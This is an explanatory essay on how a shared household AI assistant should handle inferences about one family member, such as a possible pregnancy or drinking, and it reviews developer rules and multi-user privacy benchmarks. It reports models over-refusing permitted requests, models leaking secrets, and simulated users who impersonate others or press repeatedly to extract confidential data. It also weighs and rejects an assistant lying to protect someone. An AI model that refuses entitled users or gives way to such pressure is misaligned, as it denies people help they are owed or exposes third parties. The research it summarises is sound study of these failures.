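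The son's influence is the main risk, especially as he set up the assistant. The assistant should not suggest him as the recipient, and ideally his mother should discuss the choice with someone who has nothing to gain, such as her doctor. It would also help to write down her wishes, such as "Tell my sister about my tablets. Don't tell anyone about my visitors," because even a loving recipient may guess wrong.

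### When she later refuses

Suppose that at 74 a mother asks the assistant to tell her sister if she misses her tablets three times in a week. At 77 she does miss them three times in a week, but when the assistant tells her it is about to let her sister know, she says no.

If she understands what she is refusing, her refusal takes priority. She doesn't have to give a good reason; she may have quarrelled with her sister or changed her mind. The husband in the drinking case can withdraw his permission on the same grounds.

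The case is harder if she no longer understands. She made the arrangement for a time when she might not see that she needed help, and a person who can't see this will naturally find the message to her sister pointless. If any objection cancelled the arrangement, it would fail in exactly the situation she made it for. But the woman who objects now has to live with the result. She may be frightened of her sister for a reason she can't put into words and could not have foreseen at 74. Under English law, anyone deciding in her best interests must consider both her past and present wishes, so the earlier choice doesn't automatically prevail.

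When she sets up the arrangement, the assistant should therefore ask her what to do if she objects later. She might tell it to go ahead anyway if a doctor has found that she no longer understands the choice. Given that instruction and such a finding, the assistant can reasonably tell her sister despite her objection, but only about the tablets. If she left no such instruction, her objection should carry more weight, and the assistant should look for help that she will accept, perhaps from a pharmacist or a visiting nurse.

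Often no doctor will have assessed the parent recently. In that case, the assistant should treat her refusal as valid, ask again on a morning when she is thinking clearly, and offer to arrange a doctor's appointment, unless the missed tablets put her in immediate danger. If she becomes terrified whenever her sister's name comes up, the assistant should contact the substitute she named, or her doctor if she named nobody else.

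## Telling no one, and what to say when another member asks

Under an inform-first rule, the assistant will often tell no one. The evidence may be too weak to mention, or the person concerned may have asked not to hear about that subject. An assistant that says nothing may never have made the inference, may have made it without keeping a record, or may have stored it and be withholding it. Each possibility has different drawbacks, and the difference matters most when the father asks directly about his daughter.

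### Not making the inference

If an assistant never connects the missing pads, the tea and the daughter's sleep record, there is no conclusion for anyone to steal or obtain with a search warrant, and the assistant can honestly tell a father who asks that it doesn't know. A company can make that connection less likely by controlling which records the model receives together, for example by never putting the daughter's sleep data in the same request as the groceries. Instructing the model not to notice isn't enough, because a model that compares several months of orders can still detect that the pads are missing.

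Telling no one is the best choice for guests, who have agreed to nothing, and for conditions that an assistant detects too unreliably to report. But it withholds information from people who would have wanted it. A girl who hasn't realised she is pregnant gets no early warning, and a husband who drinks gets no private offer of help before he drives the children. Preventing one assistant from detecting the pregnancy also wouldn't stop the girl's father from pasting the grocery list into another AI system and asking what the changes mean.

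### Making the inference without storing it

The assistant can also use a finding once and discard it, as it should after telling the daughter about hers. If it decides a sign is too weak to mention, it can drop the matter without recording it.

This protects her less than it seems to, because the records behind the finding remain. The note that stops the assistant from messaging her again also reveals part of the secret, so it should be stored in her own profile, where the assistant can't access it when handling her father's requests.

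### Storing it without mentioning it

Sometimes the assistant has a good reason to wait. It may need to see whether the husband drinks on Thursday, or to hold a message until the mother is thinking clearly in the morning, and both require some memory.

Even if the assistant tells no one, it may still carry the secret into later conversations. If the model has "she is probably pregnant" in its context while her father asks for dinner ideas, it may reveal this or change its suggestions because of it. A company can largely prevent this by storing the finding where the assistant can open it only when serving the daughter or responding to an emergency, so the model has no access to it when answering her father. Each stored finding should also expire when it is no longer useful, which for the one about Thursday's drive is by Friday.

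### Blame for staying silent

Suppose the daughter's pregnancy is ectopic, meaning it is growing outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. She collapses, and her father learns that the assistant had suspected a pregnancy for two weeks. He says the assistant shares the blame, because one sentence from it could have got her to a doctor.

Punishing an assistant would be pointless, so the blame would have to fall on the company that designed it. If the assistant had told nobody, the father's accusation would be serious, because his daughter could have used the warning. If it had told her privately and offered to find her a clinic, she would have had much the same chance to act as a girl with a positive home test. Her father's remaining complaint would be that it didn't tell him too. A company has to decide whether to tell parents by considering all the families with similar signs, including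 the many whose daughters aren't pregnant, but after a death people look only at the family in which a warning would have helped. When the girl collapses, the assistant should call an ambulance and tell the crew that she may be pregnant, because they need to know that to treat her.

The charge is harder to answer if the assistant took part in what went wrong, for example by planning a drive for the husband when it had good reason to think he would be drunk.

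A company can avoid only some of the blame by making sure its assistant never finds anything out. We wouldn't blame a housekeeper for not searching a girl's drawers, but we would blame her for turning up the radio when she heard someone fall. In *Tarasoff*, the California court likewise held therapists responsible for dangers they should have recognised as well as for those they did. Yet a stored finding is evidence that the company knew, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep its assistant from finding things out, even where the people it serves would want to know.

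One parent in the Pittsburgh study by Luria and colleagues disliked the idea of an agent that could keep a secret, but also disliked the idea of one that might hurt someone by revealing it.

### "Is my daughter pregnant?"

The father hears his grocery summary, then asks the speaker, "Is my daughter pregnant?" The assistant can answer, decline, deflect or lie.

If the assistant answers "She may be", it gives him a suspicion that is probably false and takes away her choice of whether to tell him. He asked this time, but asking doesn't give him a right to know.

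The assistant can decline by saying, "I don't answer questions about other people's health. You could ask her." This is honest, but people tend to hold a refusal against whoever gives it. In the seven experiments of *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), observers trusted people less when they withheld personal information and preferred those who admitted even questionable behaviour. A refusal stands out more in conversation than on a page. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked 1,811 people to imagine choosing a restaurant. Some saw a page from a review site without a hygiene grade, while others heard a recorded phone call in which the restaurant's host said, "I'm not prepared to share that information." Those who heard the call were much less willing to eat there, and less willing still if the host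 paused first. A second experiment found a similar reaction when Google's voice assistant reported that the owner had decided not to give a grade.

The people and businesses in these experiments were hiding facts about themselves, whereas the assistant is withholding a fact about someone else. The father may therefore direct his distrust at his daughter, even though she hasn't refused to tell him anything. But participants in the 2016 experiments judged people harshly when those people had chosen to withhold information, so he may resent the refusal less if he knows that the assistant gives the same one to every member of every household.

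Deflecting means answering a question with a question, such as "What makes you ask?" According to *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020), which reports eight experiments, deflecting harms a relationship less than openly declining does, and harms a reputation less than a lie that the other person detects. It would also suit a father who is worried and needs to talk. But it protects a secret poorly, because he can ask again. The assistant can get most of the benefit of deflecting by declining first and then asking whether something is worrying him.

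### The case for a protective lie

The remaining option is to lie and say, "No, I've seen no sign of that." Suppose the father has been violent and has said he'll throw his daughter out if she ever gets pregnant. He will take any refusal to answer as a yes. She did nothing to prompt the question, he has no right to the answer, and a lie would keep her safe tonight. Most people think you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and many would admire a housekeeper who lied to this father. An assistant that let him hit the girl to keep its own record of honesty would seem to have its priorities wrong.

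This argument is persuasive about the housekeeper, who lies once to a man she knows. An assistant's lie is a policy that applies in millions of homes, and people will eventually find out about it. Once fathers know that the assistant says "no" whether or not it has a finding, they learn nothing from a "no". The lie then protects the daughter only as well as refusing to answer everyone would, and it makes every other "no" from the assistant less credible, including when someone asks whether the gas is on.

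The company would have trouble limiting the lie to dangerous fathers, because the assistant often can't tell who they are. And if everyone else got a refusal to answer, a father who was told "no" would know that the assistant considered him dangerous.

A lie can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. If a pregnant daughter is vomiting and in pain, a father who trusts the assistant's denial may tell a doctor that she isn't pregnant. If she stays pregnant, he will eventually see it, remember the answer and perhaps conclude that she and the assistant deceived him together. She would also learn that the assistant will lie to be kind, which gives her a reason to doubt it when it says it has told nobody. Developers' honesty rules are also relevant.

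Answering "I don't know" can be nearly as bad. If the company keeps the finding in a separate store, the model that talks to the father doesn't have it. But he is asking the product as a whole, and he would reasonably take the answer to mean that it had found nothing.

The case for lying is strongest when the company has left the assistant no safe way to refuse. One lie might then be the lesser evil. A company can avoid this dilemma by making sure in advance that a refusal reveals nothing.

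### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the father thinks there is a 5% chance that his daughter is pregnant. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the assistant detects every pregnancy and never raises a false alarm. When it has detected a pregnancy, it always declines to answer. When it hasn't, it declines 10% of the time, out of general caution, and otherwise says that it has seen no sign of one.

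Out of 1,000 such families, 50 have a pregnant daughter, and all 50 fathers get a refusal. Of the other 950, 95 get one. A father who gets a refusal is therefore one of 145, of whom 50 have a pregnant daughter, so the probability has risen from 5% to about 34%. The general formula, where q is the probability before he asks and r is how often the assistant declines when it has no finding, is:

probability after a refusal = q / (q + r(1 − q))

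If the assistant always declines questions about other members' health, r is 1 and the probability stays at q. The table also includes a father who is already suspicious and puts the chance at 30%.

| How often it declines with no finding | Father who starts at 5% | Father who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Always | 5% | 30% |

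A refusal would double the first father's estimate even if the assistant declined half the time for no reason. When the assistant refuses because it suspects something, that suspicion is often wrong, so a father who took the refusal as proof might accuse a girl who wasn't pregnant.

Computer scientists met the same problem in databases that refuse to answer when an answer would expose someone. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three secret numbers. The database reveals that they add up to 15 but refuses to give the largest. The largest number would expose the others only if it were 5, because then all three would have to be 5, so the refusal reveals all three numbers. The remedy is to base the decision to answer or refuse only on the question and the earlier answers, without using the secret data. Anyone could then have predicted the refusal, so it reveals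 nothing.

Governments reached a similar rule through experience. In 1975 a journalist asked the CIA about the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any records. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), guidance from OGIS, the American office that mediates disputes over government records, explains that agencies also use this reply to protect individuals, since people think worse of someone merely because police files mention them. Agencies usually don't search for the records before giving this reply. An assistant that also declined before looking anything up would avoid a telltale pause.

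*When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, quotes a tribunal that saw "little point" in authorities refusing to confirm or deny if they couldn't also do so when they held nothing. Another tribunal pointed out that if an authority tells one person it holds no information, a later requester who gets no such denial can infer that it does. So the assistant shouldn't reassure the father in March that it has seen no sign of a pregnancy, even if this is true, because he may ask again in May and draw the same inference if it doesn't repeat the reassurance.

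A refusal should also be worded so that it doesn't confirm the private information. American rules on addiction treatment, in eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, let a clinic give an enquirer a copy of the confidentiality rules but forbid it to say that they cover a particular patient's records. By the same logic, an assistant can safely say "I don't answer questions about other people's health" but not "I can't discuss your daughter's pregnancy".

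### What the uniform rule gives up

A strict rule of telling no one would make the assistant much less useful. A son couldn't ask whether his mother had taken her tablets, and parents of a feverish four-year-old couldn't ask what her temperature had been at midnight. A man cooking for his stepdaughter couldn't ask whether she was allergic to nuts, which could be dangerous. A father whose daughter isn't pregnant also couldn't be reassured of that, though the reassurance wouldn't be very reliable, because the assistant might have missed a pregnancy.

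A company can recover some of this without weakening the protection. American agencies sometimes answer a request from their open files while refusing to say whether secret ones exist. Similarly, an assistant could answer from whatever a member has knowingly shared with the person asking, such as an allergy list or an appointment on the family calendar, and decline all other questions about that member. The mother could let the assistant answer her son's questions about her tablets but not about her memory. Parents of young children could get full answers until the child reaches an age that the company sets for every family, so that the start of refusals doesn't reveal that the assistant has detected something.

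Under this rule, a wife who asks whether her husband seems well learns nothing, even if he is fine and wouldn't mind her knowing. The rule also can't stop the father from asking whether anyone has bought pads since the spring. He can read the list of purchases himself, so the assistant should answer correctly and leave the interpretation to him.

### Leaks through conduct and logs

An assistant that never mentions the pregnancy can still reveal it by acting differently. Suppose it plans the family's meals and leaves out pâté and soft cheese, which doctors advise pregnant women to avoid, in 90% of the weeks when it has detected a pregnancy and 30% of the weeks when it hasn't. A father who notices the omission should raise his estimate of the chance that it has detected a pregnancy from 5% to 14%. A second, independent hint of the same strength, such as an article about morning sickness on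 the kitchen screen, would raise it to 32%. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny* warns police and other authorities about this "mosaic effect", in which replies that seem harmless individually form a pattern together.

A change in the assistant's tone can also be a hint. If it usually jokes with the daughter and suddenly turns gentle with her, the family may notice. An advertisement for cots would be an even more obvious hint, so the company should never use what the assistant detects to choose what it advertises.

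Assistants already reveal secrets from ordinary records, without inferring anything. In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*, a journalist describes how her ten-year-old son asked Alexa+ to show recent orders. It displayed and read out all his hidden presents. PhoneArena's *Alexa is the new Grinch* reports an older case in which Alexa announced the arrival of a girl's Christmas camera, although Amazon had said it would not reveal likely presents. Alexa could announce the arrival of a pregnancy test in the same way.

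An assistant should take as much care with its logs as with what it says. An entry such as "private health message sent to daughter, 4.10 pm" gives away most of the secret even if nobody else can open the message. For the same reason, American rules on addiction treatment let a general hospital acknowledge that someone is there, provided this doesn't reveal an addiction, but require a centre known only for treating addiction to have the patient's written consent or a court order. An assistant should therefore send findings through the same private channel as parcel notices and homework reminders, so that the presence of a message reveals nothing about its subject.

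The father's original question, about what had changed in the shopping since the spring, is harder to answer. Leaving out the pads because they are sensitive would be a selective silence, and he might notice the gap when he read the list. Using only harmless data isn't always safe either, since, as *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* points out, people can sometimes infer the protected data from the rest. The best solution is for the company to fix the format beforehand, such as the total and the five largest changes in spending. Pads cost little, so they would rarely appear. If they did, the assistant should list them without comment, as it would in any other house.

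### Helping someone without naming the finding

The assistant might use a finding to help the person it concerns without telling anyone, perhaps because she has no private device. Planning dinners without pâté might protect the daughter and would barely inconvenience the others. But her father can see the menu, and the assistant would be changing her meals because of a guess she didn't know about and couldn't correct.

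Acting on secret information exposes it in other fields too. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider an organisation that watches its own auditor. If the auditor looks only where someone has reported wrongdoing, the organisation can work out that someone talked. An auditor who also checks places nobody has reported gives the whistleblower some cover.

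A shared assistant can similarly avoid revealing what it has noticed about one person by giving everyone the same help. It can suggest a backup driver for every trip with children, or show the date on the kitchen screen in every home, which would help the mother without singling her out. Such measures have to require little effort and be generally useful, since people stop reading warnings that rarely apply to them.

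The assistant has more freedom in private. If the daughter asks on her own phone what to take for back pain, it can tell her to check with a pharmacist if there is any chance she is pregnant, as it should tell any woman who might be. If she asks why, it should give her the real reason. It shouldn't act on a finding in any way it would be unwilling to explain to the person concerned. So it shouldn't quietly remove whisky from the husband's repeat order or tell him it is out of stock. One participant in the Pittsburgh study would have accepted diet advice from a service she had signed up for, but didn't want an agent to "randomly tell me that I should change my eating". She would probably have liked it even less if the agent had changed her food without telling her.

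Secretly helping the person is also a poor substitute for telling them. If the daughter is pregnant, leaving risky foods off the menu may spare her an infection, but it won't help her decide whether to continue the pregnancy while she still has a choice.

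## How developers' rules and current models handle several people's information

A company can decide that its assistant will tell the daughter first and decline to answer her father's questions. But the company will usually build the assistant on a language model that follows rules set by the model's developer, and the model may not be able to keep several people's information separate.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

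OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

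If the father asks whether his daughter is pregnant, an honest assistant can't falsely answer "no" or "I don't know". One could read transparency as a reason to tell him everything, and care for the daughter as a reason not to. Openly refusing to discuss other people's health is compatible with both transparency and care for her.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the Spec that resemble the pregnancy and drinking cases. In one, a user who confided a pregnancy to ChatGPT in an earlier conversation asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. In the other, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT should write a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. So OpenAI wants its models to protect people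 who aren't using them. But in both examples the user already knows the secret and the model only has to keep it from others, whereas in the kitchen case the user is the father, who doesn't know it.

The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism is fair here, because a model could handle both examples correctly by never mentioning sensitive facts to outsiders, and still tell the father about his daughter.

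Another example that thezvi quotes is closer to a finding. A user asks GPT to order pad thai, and GPT has seen in an old order confirmation that the user has a severe peanut allergy, which the user never mentioned to it directly. GPT should raise the allergy with the user and offer to add a note to the order. OpenAI counts sending the restaurant the note without asking as a breach of contextual integrity. This is the inform-first rule on a small scale. However, the user is also the person with the allergy, so the example can't show whether GPT should speak to the user or to the person concerned when they are different people.

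The Spec's chain of command has a similar gap. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both, but this order doesn't by itself rank a father and a daughter who use the same device. When two instructions have equal rank, the model normally follows the later one. For example, if someone has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, GPT should check with them and order it if they confirm. The same rule would help the husband who wants to withdraw his permission for his wife to hear about his drinking. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly.

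A rule that later instructions override earlier ones could do harm when the instructions come from different people. For example, a daughter might tell the assistant to keep her health private, and a week later her father might tell it to report anything unusual about the family. If the assistant treats them both as "the user", his instruction cancels hers. To prevent this, the developer would have to tell the model that each member has authority over their own information and that a later speaker can't take that authority away.

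It also matters which rules a user can change, because a default that protects the daughter would be of little use if her father could switch it off. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to thezvi, the new version puts more emphasis on root-level rules as protection against exposing private personal information, but the allergy example shows a default that the user can override.

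OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI clarified its guidance on teenagers in August 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The principles would clearly apply if the daughter asked about a missed period, but when her father asks about the groceries, the user is an adult. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

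### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. The constitution mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and leaves much to Claude's judgment, but sets firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action.

The constitution is stricter about lying than many people are. Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone, even with a white lie or a technically true statement meant to mislead. This rules out lying to a violent father to protect his daughter. Claude may openly decline to answer, however. It should normally volunteer useful information, but other considerations, including harm to third parties, can outweigh this. An assistant that followed these rules could therefore refuse to discuss the daughter's health with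 him.

Anthropic asks Claude to weigh privacy alongside many other values. Where several people use Claude together, the company that deploys it can specify who has authority over what. This is more useful for a household than a single category of "user", but it leaves the hard decision to that company, which could give the authority to whoever registered the account. Claude should adapt if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but it should not guess someone's age from weak evidence. Like OpenAI's principles for teenagers, this guidance concerns the person in the conversation.

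Neither developer's general principles determine whom a shared assistant should tell about a finding. Both sets of principles allow an inform-first rule, but a company would have to add it.

### Models trained on one user at a time

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model may struggle to serve several people even with good rules. Developers usually train models on conversations that have one slot for system instructions, one for the user and one for the model's reply. If three people speak, the software typically puts all their messages into the user slot and labels each with the speaker's name. The model has to work out from the text who said what and who may know it.

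The training goals have the same limitation. In one stage, the model learns to imitate good answers to a single conversation. In another, it learns from human preferences, which developers usually reduce to one score per answer. If an answer pleases the father and harms the daughter, one score can't represent both effects.

Yang and colleagues instead describe a shared assistant's task as a choice among possible actions:

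choose the action *a* that maximises Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), provided that *a* is in F(C_share, Π)

Here Uᵢ measures how good the action is for person *i*, including its effect on their privacy. Cᵢ is that person's private information, pᵢ is their level of authority, and wᵢ is the weight the assistant gives their interests. C_share is the information the assistant may use for everyone, Π is the set of access rules, and F is the set of actions those rules allow.

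The condition at the end protects the daughter. Suppose that telling the father about the pregnancy has a value of 4 for him and −10 for her. With equal weights, the total is −6, so the assistant stays silent. If the company gives the father, as the account holder, three times the weight, the total becomes 12 − 10 = 2, and the assistant tells him. But if an access rule forbids telling him, that option is excluded whatever the weights are. The inform-first rule is an access rule of this kind, with exceptions for danger.

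The formula doesn't specify who should write the access rules. Yang and colleagues think that authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. In a home, ownership and consent often conflict.

It is also unclear whose private information a finding is. The assistant forms its suspicion from the grocery list, which the father can read, and the sleep record, which belongs to the daughter. An access rule that only protects existing records may not cover a conclusion that hasn't been recorded. The company could fix this by treating every finding as the private information of the person it is about, whichever records it came from.

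### Guarding a salary database

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in three invented workplaces. In the access control test, the model guarded confidential information such as a salary database. A human resources director was allowed to ask for the company's total salary bill, but an engineer who asked about pay cuts was not allowed to learn anything confidential. Some of the simulated employees lied about having permission or pretended to be someone else. The researchers scored each model on privacy and on usefulness to people with permission. The privacy score fell if the model revealed something to the wrong person.

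| Model | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol kept almost every secret but often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. At home, a model like this might refuse to tell the son the date of his mother's eye appointment, even though it is on their shared calendar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake, revealing information it should have kept secret. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, did well on both measures, so a model can be both discreet and helpful. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test.

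Models also protected privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Across models, most of the decline usually came in the first six rounds. This is worrying for households, where a suspicious father can ask about his daughter every evening for a month and knows which arguments might work. A company that tests only the first question will overestimate how well the assistant protects her.

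In another of the three tests, the models received conflicting instructions from people of different rank, such as a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when people agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. The correct answer depended partly on a fixed order of authority, which the husband and wife in the drinking case don't have.

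The third test shows that secrecy also makes planning harder. Models had to arrange a meeting by asking each participant when they were free. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of cases when participants gave all their availability and 75% when they gave only part of it. The wife planning her family's week would have a similar problem if her husband's evening schedule were private.

Yang and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt are not enough and recommend checks outside the model on who may receive what information. A separate store for findings is one such check, but it can't stop the model from making the same inference again when it reads the groceries to answer the father, so the company would also have to check the reply before he hears it. Yang and colleagues warn that filtering requests may not be enough either, because the fixes they tried helped some models more than others.

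### Secrets in group conversations

Private facts in ordinary conversation are harder to protect than those in a salary database, because they are mixed with facts that people need to know. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 invented group conversations at work. The assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about that person from earlier private conversations. The notes might mention a chronic illness and the lighter workload it requires. A colleague then asks the assistant a reasonable question in front of the group, for example about scheduling. A good answer gives the employee's workload limit without mentioning the illness.

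The researchers gave each model the same material in one-to-one and group conversations, along with a note naming who must not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of one-to-one conversations and 27% of group conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 10% and 23%. Without any note, on the full set of group conversations, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%.

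The last two figures are more relevant to the pregnancy case, because nobody would have written the note. The daughter may not know there is anything to keep from her father, and she could not warn the assistant without telling it what she wants to hide.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then tried two defences that other researchers had proposed. One adds general privacy instructions to the prompt, at three levels of strictness. The other, PrivacyChecker, makes the model reason about privacy in separate steps before it answers. They counted an answer as useful if it used at least one relevant fact from the notes.

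| Model | No defence: leaks / useful | Strictest instructions: leaks / useful | PrivacyChecker: leaks / useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% / 82% | 9% / 66% | 13% / 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% / 75% | 9% / 66% | 18% / 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% / 81% | 51% / 77% | 31% / 75% |

Strict instructions removed most leaks from the two large models but made them noticeably less useful. PrivacyChecker more than halved Gemini's leaks and barely reduced its usefulness, but the extra reasoning takes time, and an assistant in a kitchen has to answer quickly. Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model, still leaked in almost a third of conversations. Families who run a small model on their own computer so that no company receives their data might therefore have less privacy from one another.

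The researchers also looked for the cause of each leak by asking the models simpler questions about the same conversations, such as who was present and who already knew the secret. The small Llama models often failed to identify who was in the conversation. The large models mostly identified the participants correctly, but either misjudged what was appropriate for the whole group or answered all the questions correctly and leaked the secret anyway. A company therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it would tell a father about his daughter's pregnancy, and has to test the model in that situation.

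### Assistants with a single loyalty

A company could try to avoid the problem by giving each household member a separate assistant, as Luria and colleagues suggested. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether an AI agent can stay loyal to one person while dealing with another, for example by selling the person's car without revealing the lowest price the owner would accept. Nine of 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused reasonable requests from the person they were serving. Instructions and further training changed the balance between leaks and unnecessary refusals, but didn't achieve low rates of both.

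One part of the test covers other people's confidences, such as the names of those who witnessed an incident at work. The agent fails if it reveals them, even if it keeps all its user's secrets. The father's separate assistant would need this kind of discretion about his daughter, although she isn't its user.

Separate assistants may also influence each other. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave 2,533 agents private information about invented people and let them post on a simulated social network. An agent was several times more likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing another agent do so. In a further experiment, leak rates were still above 37.8% when agents had explicit privacy instructions. A family would have far fewer agents, with less reason to chat, but if the son's agent shared his medical news on the family calendar, his mother's agent might start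 sharing hers.

### What a test at home would measure

None of these tests shows whom a current model would tell about the possible pregnancy. The two main ones are set in workplaces, and Ruzzetti and colleagues point out that norms in families may be less explicit. Both also use private information already stored in a database or in the assistant's notes, rather than something the assistant detects itself.

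Testers could use pairs of invented households that are identical except that the daughter in one has stopped adding pads to the shopping list. The father makes the same request in both, and the testers record what the assistant tells each member, on which device, and whether the father gets a correct grocery total.

Testers would first need to know whether the model infers the pregnancy, because a model that missed it would appear to be keeping it confidential. In a separate run, they could give the model the same records and ask directly what might explain the changes.

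The paired homes would also reveal indirect leaks. The testers could show people the assistant's replies to the father from both homes, with the list of purchases removed, and ask which home's list was missing the pads. Guessing correctly half the time would be no better than chance, but being right 80% of the time would mean that the assistant's wording or choice of topics reveals the difference, even if it never mentions a pregnancy.

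Changing one detail at a time would show what the model bases its decision on:

| Change | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The mother, father or daughter registers the account | Whether the model favours the account holder |
| The daughter is 12, 14, 16 or 18 | How much weight it gives to parental authority |
| The missing pads belong to her sister | Whether it messages the wrong person |
| The husband drinks alone, or just before the school run | Whether it warns his wife only when there is danger |
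| The mother understands the message, or doesn't | Whether it looks for another recipient too early or too late |
| The father asks once, or every evening for ten days | Whether he can wear the assistant down |

A home test would be harder to score than the office tests, where the rules determine who may see a salary. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 judgments of AI agents' messages from 599 people and found that a model judged new messages more reliably if it could see people's verdicts and explanations for other replies to the same request. A home test could use this method, but it should collect judgments from parents, teenagers and older people separately. If most of the judges were parents, an assistant might get a high average score even if most teenagers found it unacceptable.

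The test would also have to be large. If an assistant leaked nothing in 300 trials, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, based on a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. At that rate, ten million homes with one finding a year each would have about 100,000 leaks a year. The test would have to measure missed warnings just as carefully, because an assistant that never told anyone anything would score perfectly on confidentiality even if it failed to warn anyone that a drunk father was about to drive his child to school.

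Finally, the testers should examine the finished product as well as the model, since its logs and notifications can also give a finding away.
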